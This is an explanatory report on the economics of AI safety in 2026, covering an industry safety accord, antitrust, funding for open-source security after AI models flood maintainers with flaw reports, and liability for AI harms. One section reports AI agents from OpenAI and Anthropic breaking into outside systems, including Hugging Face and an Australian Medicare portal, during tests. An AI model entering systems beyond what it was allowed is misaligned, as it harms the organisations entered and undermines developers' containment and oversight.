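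The accord's commitments follow from its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. CNA reports the dates that the companies and officials settled on 3 December.

| Commitment | Date | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Announce how the company will introduce internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Each company, for its own models |
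| Form an internal team to monitor safety | 31 December 2026 | Each company |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Each company, for its own audit |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Each company |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company |
| Meet regularly to agree on common standards | None | Each company, in staff time |

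Only the last row is a joint effort, and it needs no common budget. The other rows cover what each company spends on its own products. Outsiders benefit if the controls work, but a rival cannot use Meta's internal team or OpenAI's board committee. The accord could therefore greatly increase spending on safety without adding any money to a common budget.

With six large customers for audits, auditing firms may have a reason to train staff and develop methods, and smaller developers could later hire those staff or copy those methods. But the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose an undemanding one, and six audits done in six ways will be hard to compare. Even companies that would rather not pay for a body that certifies auditors therefore have a reason to want one.

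### Competition law and joint safety work

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices, release dates, or rules that keep others out. According to Business Today, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that AI companies could coordinate on safety without that legal risk. Lehane said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety.

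He is probably right about tests and standards. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires American courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Partners who notify the authorities of their venture also owe only ordinary damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. Congress later extended similar treatment to bodies that develop standards.

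An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Competitors who agreed to train smaller models or delay releases would be limiting what they sell, and courts are hostile to such agreements even when the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Fudenberg and Koh found that developers can be better off pacing development together, so an antitrust waiver would matter most for the kind of cooperation that theory recommends most strongly.

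Experience in other industries gives regulators reason to be suspicious of shared safety projects. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large carmakers of using a joint agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled without admitting it. A shared project can let every member do less, because none has to fear that another will get ahead. A waiver for AI would need to exclude such agreements, and someone would have to watch for them.

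Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a different complaint in a blog post of 13 September, accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. If the new standards required $20 million of testing a year, a company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Large companies could sincerely favour such a standard and still benefit from the burden it placed on small ones.

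His worry has a precedent. American steel companies packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The maker of the plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies' conduct was not immune from competition law. The AI companies would face less legal and political risk if smaller developers had a vote on the standards and paid fees in proportion to their size.

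Cohere does not object to common standards as such. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere signed an international declaration in November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. The ten signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear who will enforce the promises. A competition waiver would not fix that, since it lets companies cooperate without requiring any of them to pay.

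### Public money and compulsory charges

Governments have put more money into shared safety work than developers have through their joint fund. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system that can monitor others (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

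| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, since October 2023 | More than $10 million | Four developers and four philanthropic partners |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | Coefficient Giving |
| US government testing centre | $10 million a year | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | UK taxpayers |
| LawZero | C$300 million | Canadian and German taxpayers |

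(The amounts cover different periods.)

Public funding can be unreliable. The Associated Press found in November that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer that wants independent tests benefits when taxpayers fund them, just as the middle and small firms benefited from a pool that the large firm funded.

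Companies can also pay into a government-run fund. Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined as partners. Having the institute run the fund addresses the concern about companies choosing who studies them, but other developers can still free-ride by reading the results without joining.

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models, provides for an office to oversee large developers. A state can require the companies it supervises to cover the cost of such an office, as financial regulators commonly do. This compulsory charge normally pays for supervision rather than research, and it applies only to companies under the state's jurisdiction. A developer may have to pay several states for similar work if each sets up its own office.

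A national charge could pay for more. If five developers each spent $10 billion a year on computing power for training, a 1% charge would raise $500 million a year, about fifty times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in three years. Each company would pay in proportion to its spending, and none could save money by refusing to join. The charge might displace voluntary contributions, but that is a minor worry while they are as small as those to the AI Safety Fund. The greater risks are that developers would move training abroad or that the government would spend the money on something else.

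## Who pays to fix open-source software after AI finds the flaws

AI developers have also paid jointly for safety outside their own models. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other donors gave a single $12.5 million grant for open-source software security, about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised in three years.

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change under a licence. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, review changes, fix bugs and publish new versions. Companies build the software into products such as phones and banking systems. Apple has included curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, in its computers since 2001. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026) that Apple has never sponsored the project or bought support from it, which he calls Apple's choice and right.

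Open-source licences usually disclaim any promise that the code works, so maintainers rarely owe anyone a repair. A stranger who makes the repair can usually bill no one for it, because no one had a duty to do it. A company that sells a product containing the code may owe its customers a fix, but that does not oblige it to pay the maintainer.

### Cheap to find, slow to fix

Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person or a tool that feeds a program malformed input until it crashes. AI models can now find flaws by reading code and comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. About 92% were of kinds that the crash-based tools rarely catch. Palo Alto Networks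 named none of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count.

After AI flags a possible flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, fix it without breaking anything else, test the fix and release a new version, which users then have to install. According to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 that the model rated as serious, and 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

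That count was early, and Anthropic thought it missed patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. But companies that used another Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in difficulty.

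Reports can even reduce the number of flaws that get fixed. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month for security work and needs 45 minutes to read each report and three hours to fix each real flaw.

| Reports received in a month | Real flaws among them | Hours spent reading | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, unchecked | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 50, unchecked | 25 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 10, checked by the sender | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

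A sensible maintainer would skip some of the 50 reports, or stop accepting them, rather than read them all and fix nothing. Still, paying for more scanning adds little when the maintainer's time limits how many flaws get fixed, much as extra safeguards at one company add little when another company is the weakest link.

AI may also make repairs cheaper. Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, found some AI-written patches "pretty good". In Stenberg's experience, a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Someone who knows the project still has to review each patch, even a correct one.

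### What the donors gave

The March grant went to Alpha-Omega, which pays for security audits and places experts with projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Both are initiatives of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. They plan to help maintainers sort through the reports that AI tools generate. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Google owns Google DeepMind. If the groups had split the grant equally, each would have paid $2.5 million.

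One of Alpha-Omega's founders hopes to reach hundreds of thousands of projects. $12.5 million spread over 100,000 projects is $125 each, or roughly an hour of an engineer's time. Kroah-Hartman said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams, although he thought OpenSSF could help overworked maintainers.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing three weeks later, giving selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF received $2.5 million of the donations, and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, received $1.5 million. The $2.5 million may be Anthropic's part of the March grant,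 which went to the same two initiatives, so adding the two amounts could count it twice.

Credits are worth less to a maintainer than the same amount of money, because they can pay for a scan or a draft patch but not for the time the maintainer spends checking it. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after the credits ran out. At those prices, a scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would use $750 of credit. If running the model cost Anthropic half its list price, the full $100 million in credits would cost it $50 million.

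In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security through the Defender Advantage Fund. This fund puts more emphasis on repair, supporting organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic started with a few large grants, so most maintainers could benefit only through the organisations that received them.

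In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, announced a much larger commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. These are for Project Lightwell, which finds flaws, tests fixes and sells the results by subscription. The early adopters were eleven banks and card companies, including Visa and Goldman Sachs. IBM and Red Hat didn't say over how many years they would spend the money or how much of it was new. The total is about $250,000 per engineer, perhaps a year's cost, so part of it may be pay for existing employees.

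| Programme | Amount | Form | What a user who pays nothing can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grant, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Grants | Safer versions of projects that receive help |
| Glasswing credits, April | Up to $100 million | Use of Anthropic's model | Fixes to open-source code, but not work on partners' private code |
| Glasswing donations, April | $4 million | Donations | Safer versions of projects that receive help |
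| Project Lightwell, May | $5 billion | Spending by IBM and Red Hat, sold by subscription | Fixes that the original projects receive and release |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Use of Anthropic's models | Fixes and methods that recipients share |

GitHub also added $5.5 million in cloud-computing credits and funding to its own open-source security fund, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. Excluding GitHub's contribution, which combines credits and funding, the donors promised at least eight times as much in AI credits as in cash. Lightwell differs because IBM and Red Hat expect customers to pay for it.

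### What reaches users who pay nothing

Everyone who installs an open-source project's fix gets the same protection for free, even if they have never contributed to the project. For example, Anthropic found that OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote access, exposed experimental code to people who hadn't yet logged in. The project fixed this in version 10.6, which stopped them from reaching about 20% of the code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

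However, attackers can read the fix too. They can compare the old code with the new to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. If nobody knew about the flaw before the fix came out, a slow user may be in more danger during those 55 days than before.

A Lightwell subscription is partly a way to shorten that period. By its commercial launch, the service offered more than 6,500 repaired and digitally signed software components. By then, Red Hat was also offering a limited number of customers a second service that handles patches still under embargo. IBM and Red Hat also promise to send fixes to the original projects. Subscribers buy speed and testing, which are club goods, while other users may get the underlying fix later.

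Early access to patches gives customers a reason to pay, but it also gives the seller a reason to make non-payers wait. If subscribers get a patch 30 days before everyone else, a bank might pay well for that, while a hospital without a subscription stays exposed. Without the subscription money, though, there might be no patch for either. curl also gives its paying customers advance notice. Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that they would hear about a serious flaw before the October release, as would the organisations that distribute Linux.

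Much of the Glasswing work did not involve shared code. Citing an internal recording and documents, Dudley reports in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April. Fixing them protects Microsoft's customers, who already pay for the product. These repairs are valuable, but they do not settle who pays to fix code that no single company owns.

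### The load on maintainers

Some AI-generated reports are nonsense, but accurate ones also take time to handle. In April Stenberg described a "high volume high quality flood" of security reports to curl, most of them written with AI. In June he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would not handle any vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts would still get full service.

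The pause was a rough test of how much companies would pay for faster attention, and no new customers signed up. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected someone else to deal with an emergency. The pause began just over two weeks after it was announced, so many large companies could not have approved a contract in time. It is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay for a year of maintenance.

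The maintainers felt relieved, worked on neglected parts of the program and knew of no emergency during the month. Reports kept coming afterwards. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023. By late November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

Anthropic's free scanning service, which maintainers have to request, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. As Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers' verdicts were:

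- Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not even bugs.
- One recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

So 41 reports identified real problems, and 11 were still waiting for a fix when he wrote. He welcomed the reports because they improve curl, but would reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. With this service, Anthropic pays for the scan and the maintainers sort the findings. Anthropic had found its own checking too slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000.

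The same article covers an analysis by VulnCheck, a security company, of figures Anthropic published on 2 November. Of 37,966 possible flaws, Anthropic had recorded 217 as fixed. That comparison is unfair to maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet sent them most of the flaws. Of the roughly 5,100 valid flaws it had reported, maintainers had fixed about 4%. The true share may be higher if Anthropic missed some patches, but between September and November it added 4,613 findings to its records and marked only 15 more as fixed.

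Microsoft and GitHub sorted the AI's findings themselves in a trial called Codename MDASH. A Microsoft model scanned six open-source projects, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw and worked out how to fix it. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* on GitHub's blog, write that this reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The other 41 fixes had not yet reached ordinary users.

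The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. If all seven worked both days, the six projects took 84 person-days, or 14 each. At $1,000 per person-day, that is $14,000 per project, so the $12.5 million grant would pay for similar checks on about 890 projects. This estimate excludes the cost of the model and the maintainers' own work. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program among the six, said that reading and understanding a typical security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start.

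Fixing 55 of 99 flaws looks far better than the Glasswing record, but Microsoft and GitHub chose a few projects that GitHub's fund already supported, and those maintainers were probably more ready to respond than most. GitHub's security lab, which tries to handle false alarms itself, reports that maintainers fix 95% of the flaws it sends them (Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026)). Both results support checking flaws before reporting them, though careful selection of the flaws could explain part of the success.

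Outside researchers can also write the fixes, though these may still have to wait for a maintainer's attention. In an initiative run by the security firm Trail of Bits, researchers had reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases by August. Maintainers or researchers had confirmed 1,357, and the projects had accepted 466 fixes. Another 213 were waiting for a decision.

Surveys from before this year's surge suggest that maintainers already had little spare time. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a 2024 Linux Foundation survey in which half of respondents said their open-source contributions were unpaid. Lack of time because of personal commitments was named as an obstacle by 63%, and lack of funding by 34%. Money may therefore help most when it is enough to cover someone's working hours. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers, 60% had quit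 or considered quitting. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to carry out important security and maintenance practices, though projects that attract money may also be better run.

In the Linux Foundation's newer survey, people who work in software security reported that false alarms from scanning tools raised their workload by 30% (*State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026*). Many of them presumably have an employer to pay for the extra hours, but an unpaid maintainer facing the same increase would have to do the extra work in their free time.

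### One flaw and 285,000 repairs

Kumari also describes an estimate that IBM and Red Hat published in October. They considered a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps Java programs exchange data, and estimated that 285,000 of the three million Java applications in use might contain a vulnerable version. Fixing them separately would take 20 hours of engineering per application at $125 an hour, for a total of 5.7 million hours and $712.5 million.

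A shared repair would save only part of the $712.5 million. IBM and Red Hat acknowledge that each company still has to find out whether it uses the component, test the new version and install it. If a shared fix costs $1 million to write and test, the saving depends on how many of the 20 hours it replaces.

| Hours saved per application | Saving before paying for the fix | Cost that remains with the companies |
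|---|---|---|
| 5 | $178 million | $534 million |
| 10 | $356 million | $356 million |
| 15 | $534 million | $178 million |

Even in the first row, the fix is worth 178 times its cost, yet few companies would pay for it alone. If it saves 10 hours per application, worth $1,250, a company needs more than 800 affected applications to gain from paying the full $1 million. A bank with 2,000 would save $2.5 million and might pay for the fix, which everyone else could then use for free. If no company has more than 800, the fix needs a joint fund, a subscription or a donor.

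IBM and Red Hat sell this kind of repair through Lightwell, so they have a commercial reason to compare it with the most expensive alternative. Companies rarely write their own fixes for open-source flaws. They usually install one released by the maintainers. Lightwell saves its customers money only where it works faster than the maintainers, tests more thoroughly or repairs old versions they no longer support. The estimate also starts from applications that might contain the flaw, and attackers may not be able to reach it in all of them. The estimate illustrates well why shared repair is worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much Lightwell would save.

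### Why the companies paid

Self-protection explains some of the spending. Anthropic says the projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. Microsoft used its access to Mythos to repair its own products. Both companies benefit privately from work that also benefits the public. The banks that adopted Lightwell early are clearer evidence of this motive, assuming they pay for it, because they were dealing with a supplier and had little to gain from looking generous. The donors are known to rely on the software, but it is unclear how much they would have given if they didn't. A list of which funded projects each donor uses would help to answer that.

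Credits can also bring in customers, because organisations that build their security work around free use of a model may keep using it when they have to pay. Anthropic published its prices when it launched Glasswing, and in August it let business customers scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5 as part of their normal paid use. The free programme could therefore lead to later sales, but that doesn't prove that sales were its purpose. Records of how many recipients became paying customers would help, but they couldn't show what Anthropic intended. A sales motive fits cash grants less well, because maintainers can spend the money on someone else's tools or on their own time.

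The companies also gain reputation. Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), called the publicity around the model's launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" and noted that it had found only one vulnerability in curl. The donors announced their gifts publicly, which could be a way to gain recognition or to attract other donors. Anthropic also published figures showing how few of the flaws it found had been fixed, which is poor advertising. The balance between credits and cash fits a reputation motive, since credits pay for discoveries that a company can count and announce. It also fits the simpler explanation that credits are the cheapest thing for an AI developer to give.

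Responsibility for raising the risk is the hardest motive to establish. The flaws existed before the models did, but models that find them cheaply also help attackers. Anthropic says it limited access to Mythos to give defenders time to repair their software before similar models became widely available. If a developer's product creates a danger, paying to reduce it looks more like covering the cost of its own business's side effects than like charity. Anthropic described its donations as help for maintainers in a changing landscape, and did not present them as something it owed.

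Nobody has calculated what such a debt would be. If each of the roughly 5,000 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported by November took a maintainer 10 hours to review and fix, including releasing the fix, the work would cost $6.25 million at $125 an hour. Anthropic donated $4 million in cash. The 10 hours are a guess, and many of these flaws would have needed fixing whoever found them. A fair charge would also have to apply to other developers, whose models generate reports too. While funding is voluntary, each company decides for itself how much it owes.

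## Who pays after an AI system harms an outsider

After an AI system harms someone, a court, a regulator or a contract may determine how much its developer owes. But for most recorded incidents, no payment is known.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incident entries from before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers maintain. They used a language model to record who did what after each incident, based on its summary and the linked news articles.

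| What followed | Incidents | Share | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other public bodies (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine or other penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other public bodies (101) |
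| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

(An incident can appear in several rows.)

The payments varied widely. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over misleading tipping practices, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its autocomplete suggestions.

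The researchers had first reviewed the incidents by hand and identified 671 that led to something tangible, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. The other 389 (37%) had only statements, investigations without consequences, or no recorded response.

The 6% figure for compensation is rough. The language model was right about actions 87% of the time when checked against human coders. If it wrongly recorded compensation in just 3% of the roughly 1,000 incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be errors. Private settlements that news reports miss could also make the figure too low. In many of the incidents, nobody had an obvious claim to money, as with a face filter that people criticised for its narrow idea of beauty. Xiao and colleagues counted payments to those harmed, so their figures do not show how often one company repaid another for repairs.

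### Who cleaned up after the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during internal tests. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repair, which corrects a harm, from reparation, which compensates for it. In the two best-documented intrusions, the victims repaired the harm themselves, and no developer is publicly known to have paid them reparation in cash.

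In July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken in, but didn't know whose it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

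OpenAI then worked with the security company CrowdStrike to establish what its models had done. OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent assessment of their behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). It is unclear who paid for that assessment.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). It is not public whether OpenAI agreed or how much the cleanup cost. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual safety filters, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The $100 million was probably far more than the repairs cost, since Delangue wanted it for future defences. A court would be more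 likely to award the cost of staff time, specialists and lost business.

The Australian case took longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the response using documents tabled in parliament. The agency's own security staff confirmed the flaw and strengthened the system, with analysts working overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

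OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised to report breaches immediately and monitor models more during training. No repayment to Australia is publicly known, and the government has not published its costs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the prime minister had earlier warned of legal consequences.

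According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic investigated the incidents itself. It is unclear who repaired the affected systems, what that cost, or whether Anthropic paid any of it.

| Organisation entered | Who investigated | Who repaired | Cost to the organisation | Payment from the developer |
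|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside specialists | Hugging Face | Undisclosed | Access to models; no cash payment disclosed |
| Services Australia | OpenAI, the agency and other government bodies | Services Australia | Undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The largest known expense is OpenAI's review. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At $500,000 a day, six months of searching would cost about $90 million. OpenAI says that most cases so far have been low in severity and that the work will take months (Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*).

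Each notified organisation then has to check its own systems. If 100 of them spent $50,000 each, which is a guess, the total would be $5 million, equal to ten days of spending on OpenAI's review. This suggests that repaying the organisations would cost much less than finding them. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might deliberately send agents to attack them. The advice is sensible, but the organisations would have to pay for it themselves.

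### Outsiders whose work helped OpenAI and its rivals

ITPro reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not know about the July attack until Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches during the review that followed. Hugging Face's security work therefore led indirectly to the warnings that other organisations received, and showed OpenAI that its containment had failed.

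Rival developers benefited as well. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Any company that tests AI agents can use the post-mortem to check its own safeguards.

During the cleanup, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data. It switched to GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can run on their own machines. The maintainers of another piece of software may also have had work to do, because OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in it. OpenAI's first account did not name the software, so outsiders could not tell who had to fix it.

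A restitution claim for performing another's duty fits Hugging Face's case poorly, because it was repairing its own systems. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits better, because it allows the victim of unauthorised access to sue if it lost at least $5,000, counting the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems. But the act requires intentional access, and OpenAI would argue that it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face could sue for ordinary negligence instead, but courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

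### Recourse under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage. A company that sells an app under its own name counts as the app's manufacturer, and the developer of the AI model inside it can be liable as the manufacturer of a component. A company that substantially modifies a product after its sale can also be liable as a manufacturer. Contracts between the companies cannot reduce the injured person's right to collect the whole amount from any of them.

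Article 14 leaves recourse between the companies to national law, so one country's courts might divide the loss mainly by fault and another's by how much each company contributed to the damage.

Under the exception for small software suppliers, a manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its product loses its recourse against that supplier only if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the manufacturer waived recourse in their contract. The EU generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. For larger suppliers, national law decides whether a waiver is valid.

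The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia, because only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. It also provides recourse only after someone has compensated a victim. Suppose a company that builds its app on another company's model finds a fault that it could fix for €1 million. The fault has a 20% chance of causing a €10 million injury, so the expected harm is €2 million. If the company would bear 30% of any compensation, waiting has an expected cost to it of €600,000, which is cheaper than the repair. If it could charge the developer for 70% of the repair, fixing the fault would cost it €300,000. It could also report the fault to the developer, who would save €1.4 million on average if the injury were prevented.

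### A €10 million claim

Suppose nobody fixes the fault, and the app gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient needs lifelong care as a result, and a court orders the deployer, the company that sells the app, to pay €10 million. In a later recourse case, another court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the model's developer and 30% to the deployer.

| Situation | Deployer ends up paying | Developer ends up paying |
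|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay | €3 million | €7 million |
| The developer is insolvent and its creditors get nothing | €10 million | Nothing |
| The developer is insolvent and its creditors get 10% of what it owes them | €9.3 million | €0.7 million |
| The contract validly waives recourse | €10 million | Nothing |
| The contract limits recourse to €400,000 | €9.6 million | €0.4 million |

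(Before legal costs and insurance.)

The patient receives €10 million in every row, provided the deployer can pay. The risk that the developer goes bankrupt falls on the deployer, which, unlike the patient, chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or required it to buy insurance.

The waiver protects the developer only if the patient sues the deployer. If the patient sues the developer, the developer pays €10 million and can recover €3 million from the deployer, so the developer still bears €7 million. A developer that wants full protection also needs an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to cover what the developer has to pay.

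### Indemnities in AI supply contracts

A developer can indemnify its customers, or customers can indemnify the developer. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered many business customers indemnities against copyright claims over what their models produce. Customers had worried about those claims, and developers are better placed to manage the risk because they choose the training data.

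Contracts usually treat injuries differently. Developers' standard terms commonly limit liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year, and often require the customer to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the customer's own application. The row with the €400,000 limit is for a deployer that pays the developer that much a year. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but their contracts are rarely public, so we can't tell how often a developer agrees to share the cost of an injury.

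Bargaining power probably has a large effect on who pays. Hopkins and colleagues note that a few well-funded organisations dominate the creation of the most advanced models, and that switching can be costly once a company has built a product around one. A start-up in that position is likely to accept the developer's standard terms.

Recourse and indemnity terms affect who pays for prevention. Suppose ten deployers use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a €10 million claim over a fault that the developer could fix for €500,000. The total expected loss is €1 million. If the deployers can recover 70% of their losses from the developer through recourse, the developer expects to pay €700,000, so it fixes the fault. If they have all waived recourse and indemnified the developer, it saves nothing by fixing the fault. The fix would save each deployer €100,000, so none would pay for it alone,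 though together they would gain from it. Recourse gives the developer a reason to fix the fault without the deployers having to organise.

Shifting the risk to the deployer can still be reasonable. A deployer that gives medical advice with a general-purpose model knows more about its patients than the developer does and can add its own checks. If the developer had to cover injuries from every use of its model, it might charge all its customers more or refuse to supply medical companies. A waiver is harder to justify when the fault is in the model and the deployer cannot find it.

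### Contribution in US states

American law varies more, because states turn fault percentages into payments in different ways (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If the same case arose in a state with joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $10 million from the deployer, which could then try to recover the developer's $7 million share. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the deployer would pay $3 million and the patient would have to collect the other $7 million from the developer. If the developer were insolvent, the patient would lose that $7 million.

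In some states, a defendant can owe the full amount if its fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%, and otherwise owes only its share. In this case the developer would be over the threshold and the deployer under it, so the patient could claim the full amount only from the developer, which is insolvent.

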